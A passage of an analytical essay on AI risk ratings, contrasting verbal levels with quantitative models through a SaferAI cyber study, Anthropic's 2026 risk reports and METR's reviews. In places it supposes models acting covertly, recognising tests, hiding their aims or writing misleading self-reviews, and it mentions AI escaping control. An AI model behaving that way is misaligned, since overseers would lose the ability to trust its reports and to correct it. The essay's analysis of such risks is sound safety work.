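If it becomes only 90% sure, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. The risk has tripled, although nobody has found a dangerous model. A higher rating is then correct, but readers also need to know why it rose, because a company needs better tests if it has lost confidence in them and stronger safeguards if it has found a dangerous model.

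The words are also easy to mix up. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the document said "very low". Less than two months later, it deliberately changed the rating from "very low" to "low".

In September, Anthropic came a little closer to the IPCC's practice by stating its confidence, though vaguely. It wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it held its judgement about the biological threshold "with some uncertainty".

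### Estimating a risk step by step

For the SaferAI-led study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues, including Campos, tried to estimate in dollars how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They object to the usual practice of matching safeguards to levels of AI ability because a company that never measures the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it.

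They chose nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated the expected loss per year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

An invented example shows why it helps to estimate all four.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
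| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $46 million |

None of the four rises by more than 40%, but the expected loss more than doubles. A company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

#### The inputs

Murray and colleagues broke an attack's chance of success into steps, using a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so the model multiplies together the chances of success at each step, given that the previous step worked.

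They began with a world in which AI gives attackers almost no help. The figures for this came from the police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. An outside expert reviewed the figures for each scenario.

To add AI, the researchers used two public tests of hacking ability: Cybench, which has 40 practice challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task, then repeated this for harder tasks. When a new AI system scores higher, anyone can look up the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. But the risk model's accuracy depends on how well the tests reflect real attacks. Neither test measures how well AI can trick people, for example, although phishing depends on it.

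#### The experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and made a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from each other's reasons without deferring to the group.

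A study of this kind takes weeks or months. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

A computer then combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a plausible value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

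#### The results

The best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single part of the calculation accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so AI seemed to increase both the number and the quality of attacks.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead or hinder very skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think the fall was partly an error in the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI. This removed some of the extreme losses that had raised the average. Outsiders can examine this error because the team showed its working, which they could not have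 done if a company had made the same error and published only a rating of "low".

The ranges were very wide. Both groups estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies, and the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The average of the human estimates was above the range containing the middle half of the results, because a few very bad possibilities added so much to the expected loss. The most likely loss alone would therefore have been far too low an estimate.

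Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, for instance in deciding which defences to improve first. The numbers have also quickly become outdated. In October 2025 the leading model could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks. The team also modelled an AI system that could solve every task in both tests, and found much higher losses. Given what Astra could do by September 2026, that scenario probably describes the present better.

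The field is still small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes only two methods for modelling these risks in numbers: this one and another that uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

### Arguing the case at length

A written risk report can include things that don't fit into a number or a level. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and disclose any important cases where it didn't follow the practices described in the previous report.

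Such disclosures can be more informative than the rating. The Next Web led its coverage of the August 2026 report with the news that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, which readers could not have learned from the company's rating for biological risk.

When Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026, it wrote that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But their main conclusions are in words much like those on a graded scale. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already used such words in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluding that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

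In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the section on misalignment is more than 60 pages long and rests on eight main claims. They include the following:

- The models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is "low".
- It is "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere.
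- If they do, Anthropic's protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Written risk reports therefore still use words like "very low", but a reader can see which claims the conclusion depends on and disagree with one of them. For example, someone who trusts the tests but not the protections can turn to the pages on protections.

It is much harder to check how the claims combine. Anthropic gives four separate arguments for the "very unlikely" in its third claim. From two of them, based on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely". From the other two, about training, it concludes that it is "somewhat unlikely".

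Some invented values show how much this step matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is misaligned, and that an "unlikely" argument would by itself lower this to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. Together, the four arguments lower the chance to about 2% if they are independent, but only to 20% if they all depend on the same evidence. "Very unlikely" is a good description of 2% but a poor one of 20%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a model that hid its aims well enough could undermine more than one of the arguments. If the report used numbers, its author would have to make an assumption about how independent the arguments are that readers could see, though the numbers would not settle the question.

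### What the reviewers said

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report leaves out information that readers would need and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It also requires one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it. In other cases Anthropic can invite reviewers, and METR has reviewed sections of both the February and August reports.

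#### The February report

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but considers the evidence for it inadequate.

Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

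An employee who thought the chance was 0.1% and one who thought it was 49% would therefore have ticked the same box. Even if everyone had ticked it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. Coarse levels cause the same problem for readers, except that here the coarse scale was part of the evidence.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had on reflection become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again. It had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but pointed out that contacting only those who gave worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's title and wording might also have encouraged employees to rule out the danger.

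METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation of research would not rule out the danger that AI systems greatly speed it up. They might, for instance, run all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR accepted "very low" largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible account of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting employees give any percentage.

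#### The August report

METR published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe theirs as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped them from publishing, but did neither.

For the second, METR had much more access, including extensive data that Anthropic hasn't made public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The finding about the threshold is more useful to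 someone deciding how quickly to prepare, and a rating of "low" alone would have left it out.

Detailed reports are slow, however. METR's second review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. The report itself was published about a month after that date, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even that gap had become quite long given how fast AI was changing. He also noted that the trust had not asked for an outside review of this report and thought it should next time.

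The August report also includes a review by Claude. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this purpose. Such a review could catch factual errors that outsiders can't see. It is weak evidence about misalignment, because a misaligned model might write a misleading review.

### Levels with more attached

A developer could also keep its levels and add a few lines to each rating. An invented example might read:

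> **Cybersecurity: High.** Our confidence in this rating is medium because testers tried only two well-defended systems. The model fell short of Critical because it needed human help at one stage of each attack. We would change the rating if it completed either attack alone. This rating is valid until March 31.

The line about distance from the next level describes what the model still can't do, because a capability scale has no units for measuring the gap. This line would have helped with OpenAI's deep research model, whose medium rating in biology didn't show that the model was close to high.

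The line about confidence would separate a model that has clearly reached a level from one for which testers couldn't rule that level out. METR's review of the February report shows how much a second or third rating can add. It gave separate ratings for the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, whether Anthropic had explained its evidence, and whether METR agreed. For the claim that the risk was very low, the ratings were "Significant issue(s)", "Sufficient" and "Agree". From these ratings a reader can learn both that the conclusion is probably right and that Anthropic hadn't shown why, which a single grade could not have conveyed.

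The line about what would change the rating is the hardest for a company to write, because it limits what the company can decide later. Anthropic's August report partly provides this by listing ways its assessment could be wrong, such as models being better at acting covertly, or recognising tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A firmer version would name a result that would make Anthropic raise the rating.

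These additions would take little effort compared with a full risk model, and the rating could still trigger safeguards. Budescu's experiment is the closest thing to a test of the idea. In it, a few extra words and figures improved people's understanding, but most people's estimates still fell outside the official range. An expert who uses ratings regularly would probably benefit more than someone reading a sentence about the climate for the first time.

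### The case against numbers

Budescu observes that most people avoid precise figures because such figures can suggest more precision than there is. A company that published a 0.37% yearly risk of catastrophe would seem to know far more than it did. It could publish a range instead, but an honest range might be too wide to be very useful.

Errors also build up when a model multiplies several uncertain quantities. If each of the four quantities in the cyber model could independently be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the result will be wrong by a factor of 81.

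The risk of cyberattacks is comparatively easy to estimate because they happen every day, but Murray and colleagues still had trouble finding data. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. For an AI system escaping human control, there are no past catastrophes to count. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so a government that waits for conclusive data may act too late. Levels have an advantage here because a company can act as soon as it sees a dangerous ability, without first estimating how many people will misuse it.

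Experts may not know how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate a third as high. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how difficult a task the AI could solve.

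Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so a risk estimate that relied on such forecasts would probably be too low.

### What a level does with the same uncertainty

All these difficulties affect levels too. A company that rates a model below High has also judged what attackers could do with it, usually from little data and with experts disagreeing, but it doesn't publish the disagreement.

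Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and a safeguard is worth using if the chance is above 1%. The company has to decide whether to use the safeguard, whatever form its rating takes. If it publishes only "low", readers will assume the experts agreed. If it publishes the range, readers can see that the decision was close and ask what evidence would narrow the range. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing numbers they don't yet trust, because other experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

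Forecasting errors also affect both methods. A company that underestimates progress will start work too late on the safeguards for its next level. Outsiders can detect the underestimate only if the forecast was specific enough to score.

A company's own predictions need figures for the same reason. Suppose a company calls 20 independent events "very unlikely" and states beforehand that this means a 5% chance each. If the company is right, one of them should happen on average, and there is less than a 2% chance that four or more will. If four did happen, that would suggest the figure was too low. Without a stated figure, the company could reply that very unlikely things sometimes happen.
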